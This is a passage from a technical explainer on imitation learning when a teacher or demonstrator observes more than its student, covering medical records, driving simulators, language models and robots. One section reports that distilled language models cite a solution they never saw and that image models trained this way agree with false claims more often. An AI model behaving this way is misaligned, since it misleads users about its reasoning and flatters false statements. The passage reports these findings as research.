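In the simplest navigation task, the demonstrator moves up to a central square and then turns left or right, depending on a hidden variable. The learner sees only the demonstrator's position. Two harder tasks add a second turn. In one, both turns depend on the same hidden variable, and in the other, each turn depends on a separate hidden variable.

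The tumour simulator runs for 30 months, and the demonstrator decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. Benac and colleagues hid different parts of the patient's state from the learner. The hospital records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston, and covered 1,684 stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians could give a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, both or neither. The full record had 14 clinical measurements and the time.

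| Task and what the learner saw | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour, all but dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour, time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
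| Tumour, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, full record | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Accuracy is the share of the demonstrator's actions that the model matched. For navigation, the table counts only actions in the areas where the demonstrator has to choose a turn. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL was already right more than 99% of the time.

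The adjustments grew with the number of hidden variables, not the number of turns. One hidden variable required about the same total adjustment whether it determined one turn or two, while two variables required more than twice as much. In the tumour simulator, the adjustments were three times as large with the least complete record as with the most complete one. They were also largest where ordinary IRL did worst, which was around months 3, 9 and 22 when the learner saw only the time. An analyst with real data could use such a pattern to choose which decisions to ask the doctors about.

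A useful measure of missing information should reflect how well the missing columns predict treatment, not just how many are missing. Benac and colleagues checked this with intensive-care records. The average adjustment was 13.66 when the records contained only the time, and adding weak predictors of treatment lowered it only to 13.56. With the full record, which included the measurements that mattered, it fell to 5.63.

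An accuracy of 89% in the intensive-care test doesn't mean that the model could predict 89% of a new patient's treatments, because it was scored on the same treatments it was fitted to. With 30 kernels and four possible actions, the model had 120 adjustable numbers per patient, while an average stay contained only about 59 recorded steps, though the size penalty pushes many of these numbers towards zero. Benac and colleagues compare the 89% with 50–60% for earlier methods on the same task, but that comparison is hard to interpret for the same reason.

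The sizes are more informative, but they depend on β, so analysts can compare them only at the same β. Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations per experiment and reported no error bars, so a difference as small as that between 1.1 and 1.2 probably means nothing. They expect the kernels to become hard to fit when the record contains many more measurements.

### What the adjustments can't reveal

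The method doesn't recover the missing reading. In the blood-pressure example, assuming the doctors were right, the analyst could infer from an average adjustment of 2.4 that something was missing, but not that it was blood pressure. Unlike the causal criteria for driving, the method needs no diagram of causes, but it doesn't show whether a learner could safely imitate the doctors.

The average adjustment also doesn't distinguish a missing cue from a real error. If the doctors had picked A at random for 25% of patients, the data would be the same and the average would still be 2.4, as it would if a quarter of the doctors always prescribed A out of habit. Longer records might help a little, because random slips that change from hour to hour need more adjustments than a cue that lasts for the whole stay, but a doctor's habits can also last for the whole stay.

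Other methods explain the same variation with several reward functions. In the blood-pressure example, such a method could find one reward that favours A and another that favours B, then assign a quarter of the patients to the first. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version where all the rewards share a common base and their number adapts to the data. This resembles a shared reward with adjustments in form, but it treats the variation as a difference in aims. An analyst who knew which doctor treated each patient could partly check that explanation. If every doctor used both treatments in similar proportions, the variation would be unlikely to come from differences in taste between doctors.

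Some reasons fit neither explanation. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists five reasons why clinicians reject a computer's recommendation. The clinician may have heard something from the patient that isn't in the chart, disagree about the evidence, lack time, have to follow a clinic's protocol, or lack the confidence to carry out the treatment. If 35 out of 50 doctors avoid a heart drug because they have never started a patient on it, a system that treats this as a preference will stop recommending a good drug. The records don't label the reasons, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring them from patterns across clinicians, but they have not yet reported tests of this.

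### Assuming that the doctors erred

Some of the same Harvard researchers had earlier made the opposite assumption. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to intensive-care records, discarded the patients whose treatment departed furthest from it, and fitted the reward again. In their main results, they discarded half the patients. In the blood-pressure example, this method would discard every patient who got A, so doctors would appear to have always chosen B.

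Bovenzi and colleagues used data from 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. The new policies earned more reward for the patients with low blood pressure, but the gains for sepsis were uneven and larger for Black patients than for White patients. Because the researchers inferred the reward from the doctors' choices, a higher score can't show that the discarded doctors were wrong. They also sorted patients into 200 groups with similar readings and filled in missing measurements with the last known value or a normal one, which may have removed differences that the doctors responded to.

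*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives more weight to decisions where expert and non-expert clinicians choose differently. This makes sense if the experts are simply better at choosing. But if they also notice things that nobody records, the most heavily weighted decisions could be the ones with the least complete records.

Another option is to fix the reward in advance and infer the doctors' biases, as Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) do in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They simulated two doctors who diagnose too early, one because of reading too much into test results and the other because of needing too little evidence. With ordinary IRL, both looked like doctors who don't much mind a wrong diagnosis, but the new method distinguished between them.

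Jarrett and colleagues also analyzed the records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Overall, clinicians behaved as if they were optimistic about how much they would learn from the tests, but this optimism nearly disappeared for patients over 75. The model doesn't account for unrecorded information, so if a clinician skipped a brain scan because of something the patient's family said, the choice would look like a bias. Jarrett and colleagues describe their results as "as-if" interpretations, not as claims about what clinicians think.

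### Evidence from outcomes

Patients' outcomes can sometimes show that doctors knew more than the record contains. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They paired patients who were identical on all nine facts used by a standard risk score, then swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge them. If the doctors had no other useful information, a swap should make the decisions better as often as worse. Among 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and only 2 made them better.

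The same doctors made the right decision for only 55% of patients, compared with 79% for a simple cut-off on the risk score. Much of the difference came from the doctors' caution. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need admission, compared with 73% for the cut-off, but they also admitted many who didn't. So doctors can have information that the record lacks and still make decisions that look poor by some measures.

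Alur and colleagues' test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. This is a reasonable approximation for predicting who needs a hospital bed, but not for choosing between two treatments. When a patient recovers on one treatment, no record shows whether they would have recovered on the other.

Outcomes can also reveal mistakes, but only with further assumptions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that without such assumptions, private information or varied preferences could justify any pattern of choices. Rambachan studied New York judges, who decide whether to release defendants partly by predicting who will fail to appear in court. The analysis assumes that some facts, such as past missed court dates, affect a judge's predictions but not the judge's preferences. It also uses the nearly random assignment of cases to estimate bounds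 on how often detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

Under these assumptions, a judge who releases everyone below a certain risk should never release a group whose failure rate exceeds the highest possible rate for a group they detained. This holds whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. At least 20% of the judges broke this rule between 2008 and 2013, so what they learned there can't fully explain their decisions.

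*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that no test can identify the better-informed decision maker when decisions come one after another and nobody sees the results of the options not taken. Testing is more promising if decision makers also forecast the results of the actions they do take. The doctors could record, when prescribing a treatment, what they expect it to do, but recording the blood pressure would be easier here.

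## A simulator-trained teacher that sees more than its student

When engineers train a robot in a simulator, the demonstrator is often another program, and they can choose exactly what it observes, which they couldn't do with a human demonstrator such as a doctor. They usually let this teacher observe the simulator's full state. It learns the task quickly because it doesn't have to interpret images. A student with a camera or other limited sensors then learns to copy the teacher.

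Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to driving in *Learning by Cheating*, whose title has become a common name for it. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, and about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. Their teacher saw an overhead map, 64 metres across, of the road, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and learned to predict the points the autopilot would steer through. The student had one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a command such as "turn left", and learned to predict the teacher's points.

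Two rounds of copying work better than having the student copy the autopilot directly. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that direct copying makes the student learn to see and to act at the same time. With two rounds, the teacher learns only to act and the student mostly has to learn to see. In the second stage the student drives, often badly, and the teacher, unlike a recording, can supply the right action for wherever the student ends up. This procedure, DAgger, gives the student examples of recovering from its own mistakes. Also unlike a recording, the teacher can supply an action for each of the four possible commands for every image.

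The student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, which no earlier system had done. It beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in the dense traffic of a harder benchmark.

### What a perfect copy loses

This worked because most of what the map showed was also visible in the image. But the map would also show a pedestrian behind a parked van. If the teacher brakes for that pedestrian, the student sees only the van and a braking command with no visible cause. DAgger doesn't help, because asking the same teacher more often only produces more labels that depend on what is behind the van. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) had already described a robot that learned quickly from a full-state teacher but then levelled off below one that learned by trial and error. It suggested this kind of missing information as a possible reason.

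The imitation gap in the walking example had two parts, and the same split works for any task. If J is the average total reward of a policy, the copy is a perfect clone, and the best policy is the best one that uses only the student's observations, then

gap = J(teacher) − J(copy) = [J(teacher) − J(best)] + [J(best) − J(copy)]

The first bracket is the performance the student loses because it sees less than the teacher, and the second is what it loses by copying the teacher. Weihs and colleagues use "imitation gap" more loosely, for any difference between the teacher's policy and the student's copy of it.

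| Task | Teacher | Best policy | Copy | Cost of not seeing | Cost of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors | 2 | 1 | −0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 | 6.66 | 30.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 | 4 | 56 |

In the four-door task, from Weihs and colleagues, the teacher never enters the code that its student needs. The other two tasks come from *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020). In both, the reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a hazard.

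In Frozen Lake, there is a patch of weak ice in a random place. The teacher knows where it is and crosses the lake safely. The student can't see it and should walk around the lake, but the teacher never takes that route, so a student that copies the teacher crosses the ice and often falls in.

In Tiger Door, the student doesn't know where the goal is, and pressing a button would reveal it. The detour to the button costs 4 points, the price of two moves. The teacher already knows where the goal is and never presses it. The copy walks straight to one of the possible places. The reported score of −54 is what it would get if it reached the goal half the time and the hazard half the time after seven moves:

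½ × 20 − ½ × 100 − 7 × 2 = −54

A student that copies its teacher can also fail at a search that needs no special moves. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor where the student starts in the middle and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that can see only one cell away should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But if the training examples cover the corridor evenly, half of the teacher's labels in the middle are "left" and half are "right", so the copying student steps left or right at random until it sees an end. With 20 cells on each side, the teacher needs 20 steps, a sensible search averages 39, and the copying student averages 381.

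In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher's range matched their own, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. But the largest mismatches weren't always the worst.

A teacher that sees more does little harm if the student can infer what it doesn't see. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The arm often blocks its own camera. The student sees the whole scene once before it starts, remembers earlier observations, and has a stored prediction of how the teacher would carry out the task. In simulation, the student succeeded in 90.7% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for the teacher and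 43.4% for a robot that only replayed the prediction. On a real arm, the student succeeded in 90% of trials and the teacher in 95%, but the teacher took almost three times as long because it had to keep pulling the arm back to clear the camera's view.

### Copying only where the student can

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, leaves the teacher alone and changes how much the student listens to it. It combines imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries actions and learns from the rewards:

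loss = w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss)

The weight w changes from one situation to the next. To set it, the researchers train a second policy, the auxiliary actor, that does nothing but copy the teacher from the student's observations. If the auxiliary actor can predict the teacher's action, the student can too, and w should be close to 1. The formula is

w = exp(−α × d)

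where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the auxiliary actor's probabilities predict the teacher's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls.

With four doors, the teacher is certain of one door and the auxiliary actor gives that door a probability of 1/3, so d = ln 3. With α = 4, w is 1/81, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards. Once the student has chosen the coded door, the teacher can presumably be useful again, because the code never changes and the student can copy it exactly. ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 on this task. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, imitation −0.59, and other combinations of the two −0.17.

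The weight depends on the teacher's action as well as on what the student sees. In the walking example with α = 4, w would be about 0.24 when the teacher walks straight and 0.008 when it takes the detour. The remaining imitation loss therefore favours walking straight, which is the wrong choice for a student that can't see the obstacle, so the rewards have to outweigh that loss. Weihs and colleagues mention that the measure could instead consider all the states that look alike to the student.

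They also tested ADVISOR in realistic 3D buildings. When the task was to reach a given position, it succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find an object, it was well ahead of reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.1%) but slightly behind at the end (29.9% against 31.6%).

The drawback is that the student has to learn by trial and error from its own sensors, the slow process the teacher was meant to replace. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) adds that the weights are of little use until the auxiliary actor has learned enough. It proposes COSIL, which uses a fixed teacher from the start.

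Engineers can also use the full state to score the student's attempts instead of giving demonstrations. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses the full state to help estimate how much better each action was than the alternatives, and the student learns to repeat the good ones. The student can then get credit for looking around, which an informed teacher would never demonstrate. But this still depends on the student trying the right thing. In Warrington and colleagues' two grid tasks, a method that used the full state for scoring didn't find a good policy within the training budget.

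### Training the teacher on the student's score

Warrington and colleagues change the teacher using a method called A2D, which repeats three steps: the student acts, the teacher changes so that a student copying it would earn more reward, and the student copies the new teacher. In the notation above, the teacher maximises J(copy) instead of J(teacher).

The walking example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the teacher sometimes takes the detour when the path is clear, with probability p. Its own average cost is

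0.7 × (1 + p) + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 + 0.7p

A student copying it takes the detour in 0.3 + 0.7p of runs, for an average cost of

3.7 − 1.7 × (0.3 + 0.7p) = 3.19 − 1.19p

A teacher trained on its own score keeps p at 0, but one trained on the student's score raises p to 1, so it always takes the detour and both teacher and student have a cost of 2.

In the grid tasks, A2D was the only method that reliably found the best policy for the student, and it needed about as many attempts as training the full-state teacher alone. Warrington and colleagues also prove that plain copying leads to the best policy if the student can match every optimal teacher exactly. They consider such an exact match unlikely in practice, and warn that even a small mismatch can make the student perform arbitrarily badly.

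A2D requires the teacher and student to keep training together, so it can use an existing teacher only if that teacher can learn. This rules out many of the best driving teachers, which are sets of hand-written rules.

### Hiding what the student can't see

RAIL, the method from Mammadov and colleagues, prevents the teacher from using private information. It has two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. A single policy takes only these numbers as input, so after training the student can use the teacher's policy unchanged.

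The encoders learn by matching. Given the teacher's observation at one moment, they have to identify the student's observation from the same moment among many others. If z_T and z_S are the two encodings, the loss for moment i is

−log [exp(z_T,i · z_S,i / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_T,i · z_S,j / τ)]

where j runs over all the moments in the batch and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The full loss includes the same term with teacher and student swapped. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, an earlier version from May, explain why this should remove private information. They divide each observation into a common part and a private part. The teacher's private part doesn't help to identify the matching student observation, so the encoders have no reason to keep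 it.

The policy could benefit from information that only the teacher observes, so training alternates between the encoders and the policy, and the rewards never influence the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let the rewards influence the encoders, the teachers still succeeded in at least 93% of runs on three tasks, but their students succeeded in only 28%, 18% and 71%. Two further loss terms bring each matching pair of encodings closer together and keep the encodings from shifting so much that the policy's behaviour changes.

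In the first task, Corners, the goal is in a random corner of a grid, and only the teacher can see which one. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on every side, while the student sees only those in front. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows the location of every box in a room, while the student sees through a camera.

| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
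| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Teacher penalised for actions the student can't match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

When the researchers gave the students the same information as the teachers, all the copying methods came close to the teacher's performance, so the mismatch seems to have caused the failures. Their predictions of the hidden corner from the teacher's encodings were right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The comparison doesn't include ADVISOR or A2D, and reinforcement learning without any teacher already solved two of the three tasks.

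RAIL's teacher and student succeeded equally often in Corners, so the reported gap between them is 0. RAIL removes the loss from copying, but its teacher can no longer see the goal, so the gap leaves out the extra moves both need to find it. A teacher that knew the right corner could reach it in four moves, while one that has to try the corners in turn needs about 16 on average. The success rate doesn't show this difference because both finish within the 60-move limit.

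The method also needs paired observations from the same moment, and it doesn't guarantee that all private information is removed. It may be sensitive to details too. The May version used separate encoders and succeeded in every TunnelVision run, but a version with separate encoders succeeded in only 60% of runs in the later experiments. RAIL's encoders therefore share their final layers.

### A worse searcher can be a better teacher

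Engineers who know what information the student will lack can withhold it from the teacher by hand. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to find as many objects of one kind, such as chairs, as possible within a limited number of moves. They compared two teachers. One knew the location of every target, so it only had to plan a route. The other didn't know what was in a room until it looked inside, so it used what it could see through the doorway and its experience in other buildings to guess which rooms were likely to contain targets.

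| Moves allowed | Teacher that knows the targets | Its student | Teacher that has to search | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 91.6% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 65.5% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

The percentages are the shares of reachable targets found. The informed teacher did better with every allowance, but its student did worse. With 150 moves, its student found no more than the same model without this training. The confidence intervals for the two students are about ±7 points, so the differences at most allowances are less certain than they look. The two teachers also plan differently, one from object to object and the other from room to room, and Meher and colleagues don't attribute the result to information alone.

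A good demonstration of searching doesn't give a student the memory it needs to search. Even the better student didn't keep track of where it had been. With 2,000 moves, more than 90% of its forward steps went over ground it had already covered, and a simple program with an explicit map found 93.8% of the targets.

### A driving teacher that slows down in the rain

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the kind of driving that Chen and colleagues started with. It starts from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that plans a path through the lanes and brakes when it predicts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of other road users. PDM-Lite drives very well, but it reacts to people its student can't see and passes other cars with margins that are safe only for a driver who knows their exact speed.

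Nguyen and colleagues first limited the information the teacher's rules could use. The new teacher ignores road users outside the student's camera view and allows for weather and time of day. It responds only to traffic lights visible to the camera. The student doesn't receive speed limits, so the teacher drives at the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

This isn't enough to make a teacher cautious. RAIL's teacher learns from its collisions, so it can discover that it should look before moving. A rule-based teacher that can't see a pedestrian will keep driving, so the researchers added explicit rules for caution. The new teacher brakes near visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

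They then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each teacher and measured its performance with CARLA's Driving Score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. On Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, the student's score rose from 22.51 to 34.05. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, it rose by 1.37 points to 84.94. The gain may be smaller on Bench2Drive because short routes give the student fewer chances to make a mistake. The teacher's own score didn't change, despite its added caution. The experiment changed the teacher's view and its caution together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

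The teacher also knew the exact route, while the student had only one target point to aim for. It sometimes steered straight at a target in the next lane, ignoring the traffic in between. Here, the researchers gave the student more information instead of giving the teacher less. With three target points, the score rose from 40.70 to 42.13 on Longest6 v2 and from 87.26 to 89.29 on Bench2Drive. (A change to the student's network had already raised both scores.)

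Unlike A2D, this approach works with a teacher that can't learn. But someone has to list everything the student can't see and decide how a sensible driver would respond. RAIL does this automatically, as long as the teacher learns by trial and error.

### A lidar teacher with a camera student

So far the student has observed less than the teacher, but two sensors can each detect things that the other misses. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark, while a camera can detect the colour of a traffic light. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (2021) treats this case as a separate problem, in which the demonstrator and the learner each have their own function from the state of the world to an observation, and neither observation has to contain all the information in the other.

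The demonstrations exist only in the demonstrator's format, and a learner with a camera can't copy a recording of laser distances. The paper's framework has an auxiliary policy, which uses the demonstrator's kind of observation, and a target policy, which uses the learner's. The framework records the auxiliary policy's runs in both kinds of observation, so those runs can connect the demonstrations to what the learner will see.

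A difference in format doesn't necessarily cause an imitation gap. A photograph and a depth image of the same corridor look very different, but if the obstacle is visible in both, the student can learn to find it. The difference in format was easy for Chen and colleagues to handle because a fixed geometric formula converts points on the teacher's map to points in the student's image.

When the content differs, the student can learn the wrong behavior whether it sees less than the teacher or more. If a lidar teacher brakes for dark objects at night that the student's camera misses, the student will brake at random moments, like the clones in earlier examples. If the teacher can't tell red lights from green and drives through both, the student will learn to ignore the difference even though it can see it, because the light's color doesn't help predict what the teacher does. RAIL wouldn't help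 with the traffic light, because it keeps only what both sensors detect. The student would need rewards, or another teacher, to learn how to use its extra information.

### A teacher that has read the solution

Language models can have privileged teachers too. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and, at each token (a word or part of a word), learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for what should come next. In the privileged version, the teacher is a copy of the student with the correct solution added to its prompt. As with DAgger, the teacher provides targets for situations that the student's own outputs led to.

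A teacher that has read the solution doesn't need to work it out. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) describes a student that was trained by such a teacher and referred to a "reference solution" it hadn't been given. Zhang had a student model answer 1,000 mathematics questions and compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. One measure, the probability the teacher gave to tokens that were implausible under the student's own probabilities, rose towards the end of the answers and was higher when the solution was longer. In sequences of more than 1,024 tokens, it increased substantially over the last 40% of the answer, where the teacher favoured a conclusion that the student's working didn't yet support.

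The teacher wasn't always right, either. In a test on 5,000 problems, it got a correct answer within four attempts on 90.18% of those with very short solutions, but on only 9.09% of those with solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens. On some long problems, a teacher that had seen only the first half of the solution did better than one that had seen all of it. Problems with longer solutions also tend to be harder, so length may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

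Zhang's remedy is to start from the half-informed teacher and move part of the way towards the fully informed one:

log q = log q_half + λ × (log q_full − log q_half) − C

Here q is the student's target, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the student copies the half-informed teacher, and at λ = 1 the fully informed one. Suppose the student can either state the final answer or continue working. If the half-informed teacher gives stating the answer a probability of 1% and the fully informed teacher gives it 60%, then with λ = 0.6 the target is about 17%. The student learns something about where the solution is going, but has less reason to skip to the answer than if it copied the fully informed teacher.

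Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, students trained this way averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.9% for students of the fully informed teacher, 65.2% for students of the half-informed one and 58.2% for the original model. There were 18 shortcuts at the end of training instead of 23. That difference is small, but the average over all checkpoints was also lower, at 7.52 instead of 12.95. The tests used only one model, with 7 billion parameters. The method reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, because even half a solution is more than the student will have when it is used.

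### A teacher that has seen the close-up

Some models that answer questions about images have a teacher with a similar advantage. The student sees a whole photograph, while the teacher, a copy of the same model, sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this part typically makes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raised the model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%.

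They divide the student's training loss into a part that better fitting can remove and a part that it can't:

E[KL(T‖p)] = E[KL(T‖T̄)] + E[KL(T̄‖p)]

T is the teacher's set of probabilities for an answer, p is the student's, and T̄ is the teacher's average over all the images the student can't tell apart. The first term on the right is the observation residual, which stays the same however long the student trains. The second is the fitting error, which falls to zero as the student approaches T̄. In the walking example, the average penalty stopped falling at 0.61, and all of that was observation residual.

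The average also determines which of the teacher's habits the student picks up. Suppose two photographs look alike to the student, but the distant truck is red in one and blue in the other. The teacher answers "red" to one and "blue" to the other, which average out to a guess. But the teacher answers both immediately and confidently, without zooming in, and the student learns this habit perfectly because it doesn't depend on the truck's color.

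Dai and colleagues found both habits in four published models trained this way. The original model agreed with 35.1% of false claims about images, and the trained models agreed with 14 to 28 percentage points more. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, while the trained models used it on 7% to 59% of questions. The trained models could still find the right region when the researchers forced them to zoom.

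A mathematics student has no quick way to obtain the solution, but this student can obtain the teacher's view by zooming in on its own image. LEAP, the method that Dai and colleagues propose, trains three decisions separately:

- When to zoom: the student answers each question several times without zooming, and learns to zoom on the questions that it tends to get wrong.
- Where to zoom: it earns a reward for choosing a region that overlaps with the teacher's crop.
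- What to answer: it learns from the teacher's probabilities, with the relevant region marked on the image.

When rewarded for correct answers instead of overlap, the student located the evidence in only 42.5% of cases, compared with 78.6% when rewarded for overlap, because it could still see the whole image and could answer correctly without looking in the right place. The other two decisions also depended on each other. Models trained only on what to answer used the zoom tool on 13% of questions. Adding training on "where" raised this to 33%, adding "when" instead lowered it to 2%, and adding both raised it to 87%.

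On six benchmarks, the smaller of two LEAP models averaged 82.24%, compared with 76.75% for a student that only copied the teacher and 80.54% for the best published model of the same size and type. On a benchmark of small details, it scored 69.59% with the regions it chose and 69.47% when the researchers supplied the correct ones, so the difference between what the teacher and the student could see had practically disappeared. But LEAP was still overconfident. It agreed with false claims 10.2 percentage points more often than the original model, and it declined to answer much less often when the researchers covered the evidence.

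## A robot operator who can see past the robot's cameras

A human demonstrator can see things that a robot's cameras miss, just as a teacher in a simulator can have information its student lacks. In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot with a joystick, hand controllers or a replica of its arms, while software records the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the person's commands. A learner is then trained to predict the commands from the images. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, call teleoperation the dominant way to collect high-quality robot demonstrations. The Maniformer team at AgiBot, a robot maker, used more than 200,000 hours of such recordings for *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*.

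Matsumoto and colleagues describe it as common practice for operators to stand beside the robot, which makes the work easier because they can walk round the table and see things its cameras miss. But any cue that only the operator notices is missing from the robot's recording. The Maniformer team gives the example of an operator who closes the gripper because a side view shows that the object is in place. If the robot recorded only a blocked front view, the gripper seems to close for no reason. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision in Action*, call this an observation mismatch.

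Engineers can avoid this by limiting what the operator sees. Some operators already work from a screen or headset that shows only camera images. Volunteers in *ViHaTeleop* (2026) stood next to the real robot when they controlled it, but for a simulated robot they watched a fixed view on a monitor, as operators do in some centres that produce robot data.

### A block outside the frame

The Maniformer team tested whether a shared view is enough. They placed a block where a two-armed robot couldn't see it from its starting position. The robot had to pick up the block with the nearer arm and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways:

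- Direct sight: the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it straight away.
- Shared view, known position: the operator's view matched the robot's, but the operator already knew where the block was and reached for it straight away.
- Shared view, with a search: the operator made the robot lean over until the block came into view, and only then chose an arm.

They used each set to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, and gave each trained robot 30 trials.

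| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sight | 50% | 33% |
| Shared view, known position | 53% | 40% |
| Shared view, with a search | 100% | 60% |

The policy-averaging formula predicts the first two results for arm choice, since the robot's image looked the same whether the block was on the left or the right. After a search, the image shows the block before either arm moves, so the clone can learn the operator's actual rule.

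The 47-point gain in arm choice has a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in task success from 40% to 60% is less certain, because with 30 trials each, its interval is roughly −5 to 45 points. If a success required the correct arm, the robots succeeded in 10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 trials in which they chose correctly. In that case, the search corrected the choice of arm but did not improve the grasping that followed.

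Matching the operator's view to the robot's made almost no difference by itself, since 50% and 53% differ by a single trial. The trouble could still come from operators seeing too much, because a screen limits what they see during the run but not what they remember from before it. An operator who already knows where the block is has no more reason to search than a simulator's informed teacher.

An operator's prior knowledge is harmless if it never changes. If the block were always on the left, the operator could reach for it from memory and the robot would learn to use its left arm. Problems arise when a fact varies between runs and the operator knows it but the robot doesn't. Engineers could have a second person move the block, so that the operator has to look for it. Maniformer instead makes the search part of the instructions, which works even if the operator already knows where the block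 is. The paper also recommends keeping earlier images in the learner's input, because a robot that looks at the block and then turns away has to remember what it saw.

Remote operation can also test whether the robot's cameras show enough to do the task. If an operator can't tell what to do next from the robot's images, the robot probably can't either. Engineers can then add a camera or a search step before collecting thousands of hours of recordings.

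### Making the search part of the recording

Leaning over is a clumsy way to look around, so Xiong and colleagues gave their robot a neck, a six-jointed arm with a phone camera at the end. The operator sees the scene through this camera on a virtual-reality headset, and the camera follows their head movements. If the operator peers into a bag to find a banana, the robot records the head movement as one of its own actions, so a clone can learn to peer into bags too.

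The experiments covered three tasks: taking an object out of a bag, moving a cup from a cluttered shelf to a hidden saucer, and putting a lime into a pot. In the cup task, operators always searched the lower shelf before the upper one, so the recordings showed a consistent strategy. Robots that used the movable camera beat robots with fixed chest and wrist cameras by 45% in success rate.

Xiong and colleagues recorded from every camera at once and trained all the robots on the same demonstrations, so their result doesn't compare two kinds of operator. The robots with chest and wrist cameras learned from people who had made their decisions using a different camera. These robots' lower scores reflect both the harm from that mismatch and the disadvantage of a blocked view.

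Adding the wrist cameras to the movable head camera lowered performance by 18% on average. One explanation Xiong and colleagues offer is that the head camera was already enough, because the operator had used nothing else. If so, the wrist images only gave the learner more misleading patterns to learn, much as the extra car did in the motorway example.

### Driving by the onboard camera

Matsumoto and colleagues compared what operators could see more directly. Their robots are 14 centimetres wide and push 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of a small arena. Each robot has one forward-facing camera and doesn't communicate with the others. A practised operator drove one robot with a joystick while the others stood still or drove themselves.

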